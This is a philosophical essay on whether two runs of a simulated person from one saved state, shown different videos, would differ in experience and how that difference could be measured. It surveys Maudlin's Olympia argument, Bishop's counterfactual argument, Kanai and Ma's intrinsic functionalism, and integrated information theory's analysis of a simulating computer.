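# How Much a Simulated Person's Experience Changes with Its Input, and How the Change Could Be Measured

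## One simulated person, two videos

Consciousness research has mostly asked what separates a stimulus that a person consciously sees from one that the brain processes without the person noticing. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) point out in *Consciousness science*, their survey of the field, that researchers have given less attention to how one conscious experience differs from another. A simulated person would make a clean test case for this question. A simulated person is a computer process that reproduces the workings of a person's brain closely enough to respond as that person would. Nobody has built one, but with such a simulation researchers could start the same person twice from exactly the same condition and change only what is on the screen, which no laboratory can do with a living viewer.

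An experimenter could save the complete state of a simulation of a woman sitting in a chair, a little hungry and half thinking about a phone call she has to make. The experimenter could then run the simulation twice from that state, first with a minute of video, with sound, of a man talking about his garden, and then with a minute of a cat chasing a piece of string. The woman would start both minutes with the same memories, the same hunger and the same phone call on her mind.

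Most people would immediately say that the simulation's experiences, if it has any, would be very different in the two runs. That is probably right, but the reasons for it need spelling out.

### Programs, runs and tapes

The program is the fixed set of rules by which the simulation changes. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, writes such rules in the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that a system in internal state S that receives input I goes into state S′ and produces output O′. The program has a rule for every possible pair of state and input, including pairs that never come up. A run is one execution of the program from a given starting state on a given input, and its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through.

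Leave the outputs aside and let F be the rule that gives the next state. If a(t) is the input from the talking man at step t, and b(t) the input from the cat, then the two runs are:

- man speaking: s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))
- cat playing: r(t+1) = F(r(t), b(t)), with r(0) = s(0)

Suppose both videos open with a second of silence and black screen. The trajectories are identical for that second. After it they can diverge, and since the program and the starting state are the same, any divergence comes from the difference between the videos. (If the brain model needs random noise, the experimenter can save the seed of the random number generator along with everything else.) A difference in the input doesn't always make the trajectories diverge, because F may map two different inputs to the same next state, for example if two frames differ only in a detail too fine for the simulated retina to detect.

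Chalmers describes the state of anything as complicated as a brain with a list of components instead of a single label. Each component might stand for one neuron, and its next value can depend on all the other components and on the input. Two states can differ in a handful of components or in billions of them, so states seem to differ by degrees. These degrees may or may not correspond to how much the experiences differ.

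Philosophers have had something close to the two-video case since 1989. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks what a computational theory must hold about someone who has had a toothache for the last five minutes. There must be some program, he answers, and some state of the machine's tape, and some sequence of machine states, such that any machine that runs that program on that tape through that sequence will have the toothache while it runs. His machine is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. An experimenter could write the whole of either video on such a tape before the run begins. So Maudlin pairs an experience with a program *and* a tape, and the two-video case keeps the program and swaps the tape. (He states this condition in order to attack it, and Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that he misconceives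 the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Whether the program or the run fixes the experience is a dispute of its own.)

Another version of the case replaces the computer with rocks in a desert, which someone moves by hand, one step at a time, following the rules of a single "consciousness" program. With one input tape the rocks simulate a person in an armchair with a cup of tea, and with another they simulate the same person walking through a forest. Many readers will feel that rocks cannot have experiences, whatever the tape. Maudlin gives such feelings no weight, though he rejects the computational theory. He finds it incomprehensible how pulses of water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but no less incomprehensible how impulses in neurons do.

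### Three claims in one sentence

"The two runs would have very different experiences" contains two claims, that the experiences differ and that they differ a lot. People who then ask *how* different they are usually also assume that the difference has a measurable size.

The claim that the two experiences differ would be true if they differed in any respect, however small. For example, it would be true if the cat run felt exactly like the speaker run except for one faint patch of orange. It would be false if the simulation had no experience in either run, or if it had the same experience in both.

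Whether the two experiences differ a lot depends on what the difference is compared with. The difference between watching the cat and watching the speaker seems large compared with the difference between watching two clips of the same cat, but it may seem small compared with the difference between watching a cat and lying in the dark with a migraine. The woman in the chair is hungry in both runs and feels the chair under her in both. Someone could therefore readily accept that the experiences differ and still doubt that they differ a lot.

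Measuring the difference requires still more. At minimum, it requires an ordering, in which the experiences of the cat video and the speaker video are further apart than the experiences of two cat videos. A stricter measure would attach numbers, so that one pair of experiences could be twice as far apart as another. Someone can believe that two experiences are very different without believing that such a number exists, just as a reader can find two novels very different without supposing that there are units of difference between novels. But saying that experience changes "a lot" seems to require at least a rough ordering, since otherwise "a lot" would have no meaning.

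### Which differences count

An experience is what it is like for a subject over some stretch of time. Its phenomenal character is how it feels. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth give the examples of a Negroni's mix of bitter and sweet and the anxiety a to-do list brings on. They distinguish the felt side of consciousness from the functions that go with it, such as reasoning and verbal report.

The separation matters for the two runs because they clearly differ in function. If the experimenter asks the simulated woman what she saw, she will answer "a man going on about his garden" after one run and "a cat" after the other. An accurate simulation has to give those answers, since the living woman would. People who doubt that computers have experiences can accept all of this, because it leaves open whether anything felt different.

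Phenomenal character is also distinct from what an experience is *about*. Maudlin imagines a newly created, molecule-for-molecule replica of his own brain. On some theories of meaning, the replica could not think about water because it has never encountered any. Maudlin's best guess is that being the replica would still feel just like being him. Similarly, an animator might produce a minute of footage that matches the cat video pixel for pixel. Only the original video would show a real cat, but the inputs would be identical, so the trajectories would be too, and there would be no reason to expect a difference in feel.

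The comparison should also account for how conscious the subject is. Cleeremans and colleagues distinguish the level of consciousness, which is high in ordinary wakefulness and absent in deep dreamless sleep or a coma, from its contents, which are whatever the subject is conscious of. The two videos should change the contents, but they could also change the level if the talk about the garden made the woman sleepy. A comparison that ignored this would count her drowsiness as part of the difference between watching a man and watching a cat. The simplest remedy is to choose two videos that keep her equally awake.

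The runs could also differ in who is having the experience. Two runs from one saved state might be one person living through two alternative minutes, or two people with a shared past. Even if they are two people, that matters less for comparing how the minutes feel than it would with two ordinary people. Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, considers the hypothesis that experience depends on the particular code a brain uses for its signals. Codes vary from person to person, so if the hypothesis is right, two people may experience blue differently. Both runs of the simulated woman begin with the same code, and a minute of television is unlikely to change it much.

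Özkural's own case compares a human brain and its digital copy viewing the same scene. He suspects that the copy's experience would have a different "texture" because the physical material is different. He proposes to measure the dissimilarity by counting everything that the complete physical descriptions of the two systems do not share, including the chips and the simulation program. In the two-video case, both runs use the same chips and program, so any texture the hardware may contribute is present in both and cannot explain the difference between them.

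### Supervenience and computational functionalism

Supervenience is one of two philosophical concepts that help explain why the experiences should be expected to differ. A supervenes on B when "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco painting molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same pattern of colours and shapes as the original, because nobody can alter the pattern without altering the molecules, so the pattern supervenes on the molecules. The price does not supervene on them, since the copy, which El Greco did not paint, is worth less than the original.

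Almost everyone, including people who think the mind is not physical, accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in some form. They disagree over whether the connection is a law of nature or something stronger. A law of nature is enough for supervenience to apply to the two runs, because both would take place in this world.

But if experience supervenes on what happens in the computer, it follows only that two runs with identical physical histories have identical experiences. Supervenience also allows runs with different histories to have identical experiences. The encyclopedia gives the example of a washing machine and a paper bag, which differ in nearly every physical respect but are mentally just alike because neither has a mind. So even if the computer's states differed between two runs, we can't conclude from supervenience alone that the experiences differed.

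Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever hardware carries it out. Klein, in *Computation, Consciousness, and "Computation and Consciousness"*, defines it as the claim that phenomenal properties supervene on computational ones. Chalmers's main example is a brain in which someone replaces the neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did. Chalmers argues that experience would survive this replacement, unlike digestion, which would fail because at some point no food would get broken down. Suppose that switching one circuit from neurons to silicon turned a red experience into a blue one. The pattern of causes and effects in the brain would stay the same, so the person could not notice the change or remark on it, even if someone switched the circuit back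 and forth repeatedly. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experience never changed.

The argument persuades many people, but not everyone. If functionalism is true and the simulation captures the brain in enough detail, the simulated woman has whatever experience the living woman would have had watching the same video. The living woman would have had different experiences watching the man and watching the cat, as anyone can confirm by watching two such videos, so the simulated woman's experience would also differ between the two runs.

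This reasoning seems about as good as its premises. Functionalism only applies a familiar fact about human viewers to the machine. It doesn't show that the difference is large or measurable, since both questions are just as unsettled for the living woman. Some theories also reject the step from brain to computer. Integrated information theory, for example, identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of a physical system, not with the computation it performs.

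### An instant or a minute

The comparison so far has been between two whole minutes. Comparing only the momentary experiences thirty seconds into each run might give a different answer. If the woman blinks at that instant in both runs, her visual experience could be nearly the same in the two moments, even though it differs over the full minute.

Philosophers disagree about how much a momentary experience contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) describes three families of view. On the cinematic model, consciousness is a rapid series of stills, so at the thirtieth second the simulated person experiences a motionless face in one video and a motionless cat in the other, with no speech or pouncing. On the retentional model, a momentary episode also presents the recent past, so it includes the last word or the start of the leap. On the extensional model,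 episodes of experience themselves take up time, so a durationless instant is the wrong thing to compare.

Maudlin's condition is also hard to apply to a single instant, because he associates a toothache with a sequence of machine states, and one state alone is not a computation.

The choice of timescale matters especially for speech. A cat is recognisable in one frame, but a sentence about tomatoes takes several seconds to say, and a still of the man's open mouth leaves out nearly everything the woman would mention if the experimenter asked her about the video. A minute is long enough to include all of this, but comparing whole minutes requires combining many small differences into one overall difference. The obvious method is to average the differences between matching moments. But philosophers who think that people directly perceive change argue that a succession of experiences is not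 by itself an experience of succession. For example, hearing a tone C and then, separately, a tone D does not add up to hearing C give way to D. If they are right, an average over moments could miss part of what the two minutes were like.

Neuroscience does not yet help much with the longer timescale. According to the encyclopedia, Kent and Wittmann argue that most of the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness deal only with processes shorter than about 300 milliseconds, whereas the experience of change plausibly depends on processes that last from 300 milliseconds to three seconds or more. Tononi and Koch, writing on integrated information theory, put a single experience at about a hundred milliseconds. At that rate, the woman would have about 600 experiences during each one-minute video, and a theory of this kind would need a further rule to compare one minute with the other.

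## Whether the program or the run fixes the experience

The computer executes the same program in both runs. If the program alone fixed the experience, the simulated woman's minute with the man and her minute with the cat would feel exactly alike. Some definitions of computational functionalism, read literally, imply this, though hardly anyone believes it. Euan McLean, in *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, defines the view as the claim that the right program is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and adds that the program specifies "all aspects of the corresponding experience". He reasons that if the experience had properties the program lacked, the program could be at most one component of the experience.

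McLean is arguing against functionalism, and he seems to have hardware in mind here, not videos. He wants to hold functionalists to the claim that two machines running the same program feel the same, whatever they are made of. But his sentence also implies that what is on the screen makes no difference to what they feel.

A commenter on the essay, objecting to a related point, writes that algorithms can have inputs. Mergesort, a standard sorting method, takes a list as input and is still an algorithm. In the same way, everything a person sees on opening their eyes affects how the brain's algorithm runs. McLean replies that he agrees and never meant to exclude such inputs.

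The rules of mergesort determine every step only when combined with a list, so the same rules can produce 1, 2, 3 or 7, 8, 9. Similarly, the simulated woman's whole trajectory follows from the rule F together with the starting state s(0) and the sequence of inputs. If the brain model uses random noise, the noise counts as another input. The commenter gives the example of a program that estimates a number by random sampling. The program runs the same algorithm each time but does a different calculation for each random seed, so if the right answer is 8.00, one seed might give 7.98 and another 8.01.

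The commenter takes a similar view of minds. He writes that a computer running a good enough scan of his brain would be conscious to the extent that he is, but would not reproduce his exact train of thought because it would lack his sensory input and his brain's noise. On this view, the program accounts for what the woman brings to both videos, such as her memories and her impatience with gardening, and the run for what she sees.

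The line between program and input is partly a matter of choice. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that physics does not single out which features of a machine are its inputs and outputs, or where the machine ends. He imagines a blind user who types a maths question into a laptop. A robot reads the question off the monitor, works out the answer and speaks it. For this user, the relevant algorithm runs through both machines, and the monitor is a step in the middle of it. A programmer could similarly store the cat video in the simulation's code, and the other video in the code of a second copy. These would be two different programs without any input, so McLean's sentence would no longer imply that the two minutes feel alike. Yet the simulated brain would go through the same states as before. So if computation fixes the experience, the rules, starting state and input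 must fix it together, however someone divides them between program and input.

### The argument, premise by premise

The functionalist argument about the two videos runs as follows:

1. Experience supervenes on computation.
2. The two videos take the program through different trajectories.
3. So the two experiences can differ.

"Computation" in the first premise has to mean the run of the program. Klein (2019) writes of "being the right kind of computer", which is relevant to whether the woman is conscious at all. But she is the same kind of computer whichever video is playing, so being that kind of computer can't explain why she would be conscious of a cat during one video and a man during the other.

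The second premise follows from the woman giving different answers when the experimenter asks her, in exactly the same words, what she saw. Her answer depends only on her state and the input, and the question is the same input both times, so her states must differ.

It follows only that the experiences *can* differ, because supervenience also allows different runs to be mentally alike, as with the washing machine and the paper bag. To conclude that the experiences in the man run and the cat run actually differ, a functionalist has to assume that they do, or assume something that implies it.

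One candidate principle is that every difference in computation makes a difference to experience. *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (Tomasik 2014) comes close. Tomasik holds that consciousness just is computation from its own perspective, and that the brain performs different computations at different times, each with its own texture, which is why a spoon looks different from a fork. But he counts any lawlike transition from one condition to another as a computation. If every difference in computation changed experience, a change in the circuits that regulate the woman's heartbeat would change how her minute felt, even if she could never notice it. Tomasik might accept that, since he doubts there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious processing, but most people would want a weaker premise.

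One possible assumption, from the earlier comparison with the living woman, is that the simulation has whatever experience she would have had watching the same video. Integrated information theory implies that this is false, but a functionalist who accepts the assumption doesn't need to know which computational differences matter to experience.

Even with this premise, it is unclear whether E depends only on the states the run goes through or also on rules in the program that the run never uses.

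### A machine with three states

A very small machine makes the choice easier to see. Let s stand for a second of the man speaking and c for a second of the cat playing. The machine starts in state 0 and follows this table:

| Current state | Next state on s | Next state on c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | nothing |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | "man" |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | "cat" |

The machine passes through states 0, 1, 1, 1 on the input sss and 0, 2, 2, 2 on the input ccc. The two runs use the same table but share only the starting state. The machine is far too simple to be a person, but it can stand in for one.

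If we delete every entry in the column for c and run the machine on sss again, it still passes through states 0, 1, 1, 1 and gives the same outputs, because the run uses only two of the original six transitions, both in the column for s. But the program has changed. The original machine would have gone to state 2 if it had received a c, and the new machine has no instruction for that case.

Suppose that the original machine had an experience during sss. If the deletion changed that experience, then instructions that the machine never used affected it. If the deletion didn't change it, then those instructions seem irrelevant to the experience, and it is hard to say why a mere recording of the states 0, 1, 1, 1 would not have the same experience.

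### Olympia

Maudlin based his 1989 argument on a much larger version of the deleted column. He begins with a machine, Klara, that runs a program that supposedly produces a toothache. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. Maudlin then looks for the machine that could run the same program with the least activity.

For one particular tape, he works out which trough Klara visits at each step and lines the troughs up in that order. Where Klara returns to a trough, he adds a duplicate and connects the two with a pipe. A simple arm can now do Klara's work on that tape by moving from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others as Klara would have done, without checking what any of them contains. The arm would make the same movements whatever the tape held, so by itself it is not running the program in any interesting sense.

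Maudlin fixes this by adding floats, chains and many copies of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy still in the state Klara would have reached at one step of the run. If a trough contains something unexpected, a float moves, a chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm. The whole machine, called Olympia, responds correctly to every possible tape, so it runs Klara's program. But on the tape Maudlin designed it for, the copies stay still and the arm does everything.

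Maudlin argues that three claims now conflict:

- Running the right program on the right tape is sufficient for the toothache.
- Nothing has a toothache unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
- An experience depends only on the physical activity going on at the time.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm alone does not. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so the third claim implies that the experience must be the same too. Maudlin keeps the third claim and concludes that a computational theory of consciousness can't be right.

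He also describes smaller changes that would stop Olympia from running the program. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara, touching nothing, so that the gears would jam if the copy ever started. Or the chains could rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. A computationalist would have to say that the toothache stopped when the chains became too weak, although nothing was pulling on them.

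Maudlin uses a pinball table to answer the objection that a machine which would have behaved differently in other circumstances must be doing something physically different now. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same physical reasons, even though removing them would have changed its path after a different launch.

Maudlin then applies the argument to the brain. Suppose two perfect recordings of a person's neurons match in every detail, but between the two episodes the brain lost a synaptic connection that played no part in either. Maudlin says a computationalist would have to worry that the person was conscious in the first episode and not in the second. This seems too strong, because Maudlin himself allows that infinitely many programs would make a system capable of consciousness, and a brain with one connection fewer presumably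 still runs one of them. Similarly, deleting the c column replaces one program with another, and both could give the same experience on sss. But this reply works only for small deletions. If they continue until only the arm is left, a computationalist has to say that the toothache faded or vanished at some point.

### Deleting one branch at a time

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, bases a separate argument on this gradual removal. He starts with a machine that Alan Turing described in 1950, a wheel that clicks through three positions, with a brake that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. While the brake can be either on or off, each position has two possible successors. Once someone specifies that the brake will stay off, each has only one, and the machine goes through q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3.

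A counter can match this sequence if someone labels readings 1 and 4 as q1, readings 2 and 5 as q2, and readings 3 and 6 as q3. Hilary Putnam argued that the same kind of labeling works for any physical system that is open to its surroundings, including a rock, because its detailed physical state is different at every moment. Chalmers objects that such a system matches only one run and has nothing corresponding to the rest of the program. He says a sequence without branches is so uninteresting that a clock and a dial could satisfy it.

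Bishop responds by asking what the missing branches could contribute. He imagines a robot that looks steadily at a red square, reports its colour, and has a vivid experience of red. At each branch in its program, an engineer deletes the transitions that the robot does not take, until only one fixed sequence of states remains. The robot's states and reports stay the same throughout. If the final robot has no experience of red, then the experience must have started to fade when the engineer removed transitions that the robot was never going to take. Bishop finds this implausible, so he concludes that the original and final robots have the same experience. He argues that any rock would then have it too, and that functionalism therefore implies that far too many things have minds.

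According to Bishop, Chalmers replied that the two robots differ in an important way, because the first is sensitive to its input and the second is not. Bishop answers with the example of a broken camera, where the memory holding the robot's current image gets stuck on the red square. The robot will now report red whatever is in front of it, but its program is reading the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same.

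That seems right, but it shows less than Bishop needs. The broken camera cuts the program off from the world but leaves the program intact. If an engineer changed the numbers in the memory to those for a blue square, the program would respond to blue, but the clockwork robot would not. So someone could consistently hold that the robot with the broken camera still sees red and that the clockwork robot does not.

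The step from the clockwork robot to the rock is also open to question. The robot's parts still push one another from state to state, whereas the rock matches the sequence only because somebody labeled its states to make it match.

### Replaying a run

The experimenter could save every state of the run with the talking man and later have the computer load these states in the same order, without applying the program's rules. If the sequence of states alone fixed the experience, this replay would also produce the experience of watching a man talk about his garden.

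A fairly natural reason to deny this is that the states in the replay don't cause one another. In the original run, each state and input caused the next state. In the replay, every state is read from the disk, so altering one would leave the next unchanged. This reason doesn't depend on unused machinery.

The same reason does not apply to the three-state machine with the c column deleted. During sss, that machine still goes into state 1 because it receives s. The deletion removed only what would have happened with another input. So one can hold that the experience depends both on the states and on what actually caused the machine to move from one to the next. On this view, deleting the c column does not change the experience, but replaying the run from a disk may destroy it.

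Maudlin ends up close to this position. In a footnote he discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone cuts the connections between a brain's neurons and gives each neuron an "impulse cartridge" that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired anyway. Maudlin thinks a computationalist can easily dismiss this case. Once a cartridge drives neuron B, B fires whether or not neuron A does, so the brain no longer runs the same program. Olympia is harder to dismiss because it does run the program. It lacks the active causal connections, and Maudlin concludes that a theory of consciousness has to require these as well. He argues against the claim that the simulated woman has experiences simply because the computer is running a certain program, but he leaves open that she has them.

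### Replies to Maudlin and Bishop

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, denies that Olympia is computing. He argues that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of its activity, and on the chosen tape the contents of the troughs do not help to move the arm. If he is right, Olympia does not run the program, and a computationalist has no reason to attribute a toothache to it. The machine with the deleted column still responds to s, so its run on sss meets Barnes's condition, but a replay from a disk does not.

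Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues that the difficulty arises because consciousness seems to depend on activity, whereas computation seems to depend on structure, including idle structure. He proposes to tie computation to activity as well. On his account, what a system computes depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries out the computation, and a system can implement a program for some inputs without implementing it for all of them. After the deletion, the three-state machine therefore implements the original program for s but not for c. The run on sss is the same episode of computing as before, so there is no reason to think that the experience has changed.

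Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, presents computationalists with a dilemma. If they don't require a system to respond correctly to inputs it never receives, then rocks and pails of water may count as performing the computations that suffice for a mind. If they do require it, their view conflicts with the idea that experience depends only on physical activity. Klein tries to avoid both problems, but Bartlett argues that the attempt fails.

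An account like Klein's has to specify how many inputs a machine must be able to respond to correctly. If the only one that matters is the input it actually receives, two entries of the table are enough for sss, and Bishop's clockwork robot would probably qualify too. Klein could perhaps accept the robot and still exclude the rock by arguing that the robot's states change because of how its parts work. But he would then have to accept that something incapable of responding to a cat, a question or a fire alarm could have the full experience of a person watching a man talk. Some readers will find that no stranger than the rusting chains, while others will think the theory leaves out what made computation seem relevant to the mind.

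### Identifying states by what they would do

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, take the opposite approach by making unrealised possibilities part of what a state is. They begin with a construction from their earlier work. For a state x and any finite string of inputs w, let b_x(w) be the machine's output after it starts in x and receives w. Two states x and y count as the same if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every string w, including the empty one. A state is therefore defined by its effect on all of the machine's possible future behaviour.

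In the three-state machine, only the latest input affects the next output, so the three states behave identically from the next step onwards and differ only in their present outputs. If those outputs were the same, the construction would merge the states into one, and sss and ccc would no longer differ.

The simulated woman is different because she remembers things. Even if she watches both videos in silence, the experimenter could ask her about them a week later, so her states after the two videos can lead to different answers. However, if she saw a speck of light in one run and seeing it could never affect anything she did, this construction would not count the speck as a difference.

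It would also treat two machines as equivalent whenever they respond the same way to every possible sequence of inputs, even if one is a giant lookup table that stores the right output for every history of inputs. Kanai and Ma consider this a defect, since many theories of consciousness are about what happens inside the system. Tomasik also thinks a lookup table's experience would differ from a person's, although he grants it a shallower kind of consciousness.

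Kanai and Ma therefore add internal interventions and internal measurements. Two states now count as the same only if they would respond alike, both in output and in what happens to the internal parts, to every admissible input and every admissible interference with those parts. Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a machine that has two registers, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x.

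If both registers start at 0 and the input is always 1, the pair (x, y) goes through (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and back to (0,0). If an experimenter resets y to 0 after the first step, the machine returns to (0,0) and the first output of 1 arrives one step late. A lookup table could produce the same outputs as the undisturbed machine for every sequence of inputs, but it has no y for the experimenter to reset.

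Kanai and Ma make a similar comparison with an "unfolded" circuit, which has a new pair of parts for every time step and produces the same outputs as the original machine for any input up to a fixed length. To hold y at 0 throughout, an experimenter has to interfere with only one part of the original machine but a whole series of parts in the unfolded circuit, so the two have different internal organisations. A device that only plays back the outputs of one run fails an easier test, because it can't respond to a different input.

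To deal with Olympia, Kanai and Ma require that the parts responsible for unrealised possibilities also help to produce the system's present state. In the machine with two registers, y does this, because the machine reads it and writes to it at every step. Olympia's motionless copies of Klara do not, so they don't belong to the relevant organisation. (Kanai and Ma actually describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, which seems to be a slip, since in Maudlin's design the arm is what moves.)

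Whether deleting the c column matters depends on how the machine is built. If a separate box handles c and stays switched off during sss, removing the box is like removing a copy of Klara, and the relevant organisation stays the same. If the same parts handle both s and c, the deletion alters a part in use, and the organisation changes. A brain is probably more like the second machine. Many of the simulated cells that help the woman see the man's face would also help her see the cat, so removing her ability to see cats without disturbing the cells she is using to see the man would be hard.

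This makes Olympia look less like a brain, but it doesn't entirely remove Maudlin's worry. A working part could also "rust", losing its response to c while still responding to s exactly as before. Kanai and Ma would count that as a change of organisation. They don't explain why an unused capacity should matter to the present experience when it belongs to a working part but not when it belongs to an idle one.

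### One organisation, two paths

Kanai and Ma prove that if a property relevant to consciousness depends only on a system's internal organisation, then any two systems with the same organisation share that property. They acknowledge that the result rests mostly on their definitions. They want to apply it to a brain and its simulation, but it can also apply to two runs of the simulated woman, which have the same program, hardware and organisation. If "seeing a cat" were a property of the kind the theorem covers, she would be seeing a cat in both runs or in neither.

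The theorem must therefore concern properties such as being able to see cats. To get from there to what the woman is experiencing at a given moment, one has to add which state she is in, and for a whole minute one has to add her path through the states. The construction does help with this, because it gives each state its own place in the organisation. A state that would lead her to say "a cat" has a different place from one that would lead her to say "a man". The organisation would then determine which experiences are possible for her, and the path would determine which of them she has. (A commenter on McLean's essay suggests measuring changes in a mind by how far its behaviour diverges from what it would otherwise have been.)

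Concluding that states with different places in the organisation feel different still requires a further premise, and its plausibility depends on how finely one divides the states. Kanai and Ma allow a system to have several legitimate divisions, coarse and fine, and leave open which of them matters for consciousness. They require, among other things, that the current group of states, together with the input and any intervention, determine the next group. In the three-state machine, states 1 and 2 could form a single group called "showing something". Either input moves the machine from state 0 into this group and keeps it there. As long as nobody measures or interferes with anything that separates state 1 from state 2, the coarse division meets the requirement, and under it sss and ccc follow the same path.

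## Theories on which the computer's experience does not follow the video

On a computational view, the simulated woman sees a cat because the simulation passes through the states that a cat video produces. Several theories instead tie experience to physical features of the brain that an ordinary computer may lack, however good its simulation. On these theories, the woman could correctly say what each video showed without having experienced either one.

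Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, is the most precise of these theories. Its supporters have worked out, unit by unit, what it implies for a small computer.

### From experience to causes

IIT starts from properties that its supporters believe every possible experience has. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, give the example of someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and her own body. Her experience exists for her, it is this specific experience, and it forms a single whole. It has definite limits, which exclude the wall behind her head, and a structure, in which her body is on the bed and the bed is in the room. Albantakis and colleagues then look for a physical counterpart to each of these properties. They hold that to exist physically is to affect things and be affected by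 them, so the counterparts all concern causes and effects.

The calculation begins with a substrate, a set of units such as neurons or logic gates that an experimenter can observe and manipulate. A table gives the probability of each possible next state for every state the experimenter could set the units to. Like the table for the three-state machine, it includes states that may never occur, but it describes physical parts rather than a program.

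Suppose two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and each copies the other's last value. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. IIT measures the effect of the present state as p × log₂(p / chance), where p is the probability of the next state given the present one, and chance is its probability given a randomly chosen starting state. Here p is 1 and chance is 1/4, so the effect is 1 × log₂(1 / ¼) = 2. IIT uses a similar calculation for what could have caused the present state.

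If each unit copied itself instead, the result would still be 2, although A and B would not influence each other. To tell these cases apart, IIT defines a system's integrated information, written φs, as how much would be lost under the least damaging way of cutting the system into parts. The possible cuts include ones that block influence in only one direction. When A and B copy themselves, a cut between them loses nothing, so φs is 0. When they copy each other, any cut between them loses something. If A influences B but B never influences A, a cut that blocks influence from B to A loses nothing, so φs is again 0. IIT therefore implies that a feed-forward system, in which signals never loop back, is not conscious as a whole.

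Many overlapping sets of units can have a φs above 0, but in IIT only the set with the highest value, called a complex, counts as a subject. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, two units together have a φs of 0.17. Adding a third lowers it to 0.13, and one of the two has only 0.06 on its own, so the pair is the complex. The units could be atoms, neurons or groups of neurons, and likewise only the scale with the highest φs counts.

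Groups of units within the complex also have their own causes and effects within it. IIT calls these causes and effects distinctions, and calls the overlaps between them relations. Distinctions and relations together make up the cause-effect structure, which IIT identifies with the experience. In IIT, the structure's form accounts for how the experience feels, and the sum of its integrated information, written Φ, accounts for how much consciousness there is.

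Under IIT, too, a living woman would have different experiences during the two videos, because the structure depends on the complex's current state, and the man and the cat would put her brain into different states. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) describes perception as a stimulus triggering meanings that belong to the brain's own structure. On this account, a dream that put her brain into the same state as the cat video would feel the same as watching the video.

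According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), inactive neurons also contribute to the experience under IIT, but only if they could fire. IIT therefore contradicts Maudlin's claim that experience depends only on the physical activity at the time. Under IIT, rust that disabled an idle part of a complex could change the experience, which is the kind of result Maudlin found absurd.

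Marshall and colleagues cite several findings in favour of IIT. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but is not essential for consciousness, which they attribute to its modular, feed-forward circuits. IIT also inspired a test in which doctors stimulate the brain magnetically and measure how complex its electrical response is. The test reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious people, including those under anaesthesia. These findings support the idea that a conscious brain needs both integration and a large range of possible states. They are not evidence for IIT's exact calculation, which is far too large to carry out on a brain.

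### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the calculation to a small system and to a computer that simulates it. The system has four units, P, Q, R and S. Each is either on or off, and they influence one another. The computer has 117 units and is a miniature stored-program computer, meaning it keeps its instructions in memory.

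Four of the computer's registers hold the current values of P, Q, R and S, and other registers hold the rules for how the four-unit system changes. A selector circuit uses the current values and the rules to find the next values. A buffer then holds these until a clock lets the registers update. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the original system, but its four registers go through the same sequence of states as that system for as long as both keep running.

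The original system formed a single complex with many distinctions and relations, and its Φ was high for its size. The computer as a whole had a φs of 0 and broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. So according to IIT, the two systems do not have equivalent experiences, even though they are functionally equivalent.

The researchers then replaced the original system with one whose four units follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The new system had a very different cause-effect structure. The computer simulated it just as accurately, but the computer's own cause-effect structures stayed simple and changed little.

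Marshall and colleagues attribute the result to the computer's bottlenecks, the few central parts through which most of its signals have to pass. They report that using larger components instead of individual gates as the units does not change the result, because the groupings that IIT allows do not match P, Q, R and S, and the bottlenecks remain. They add that a bigger computer of the same design could simulate any system and would still break up.

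Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, had already argued that an ordinary computer would probably break up into many small parts, whatever software it ran. "Probably" seems right because nobody has done the calculation for a computer large enough to simulate a brain. The conclusion about such a computer depends on its having the same kind of architecture as the 117-unit computer.

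IIT allows for consciousness in silicon. Albantakis and Tononi say that an artificial brain would be conscious if its physical parts had much the same causal structure as a natural brain. IIT is therefore compatible with experience surviving in Chalmers's example of replacing neurons with chips, provided that the chips affect one another as the neurons did.

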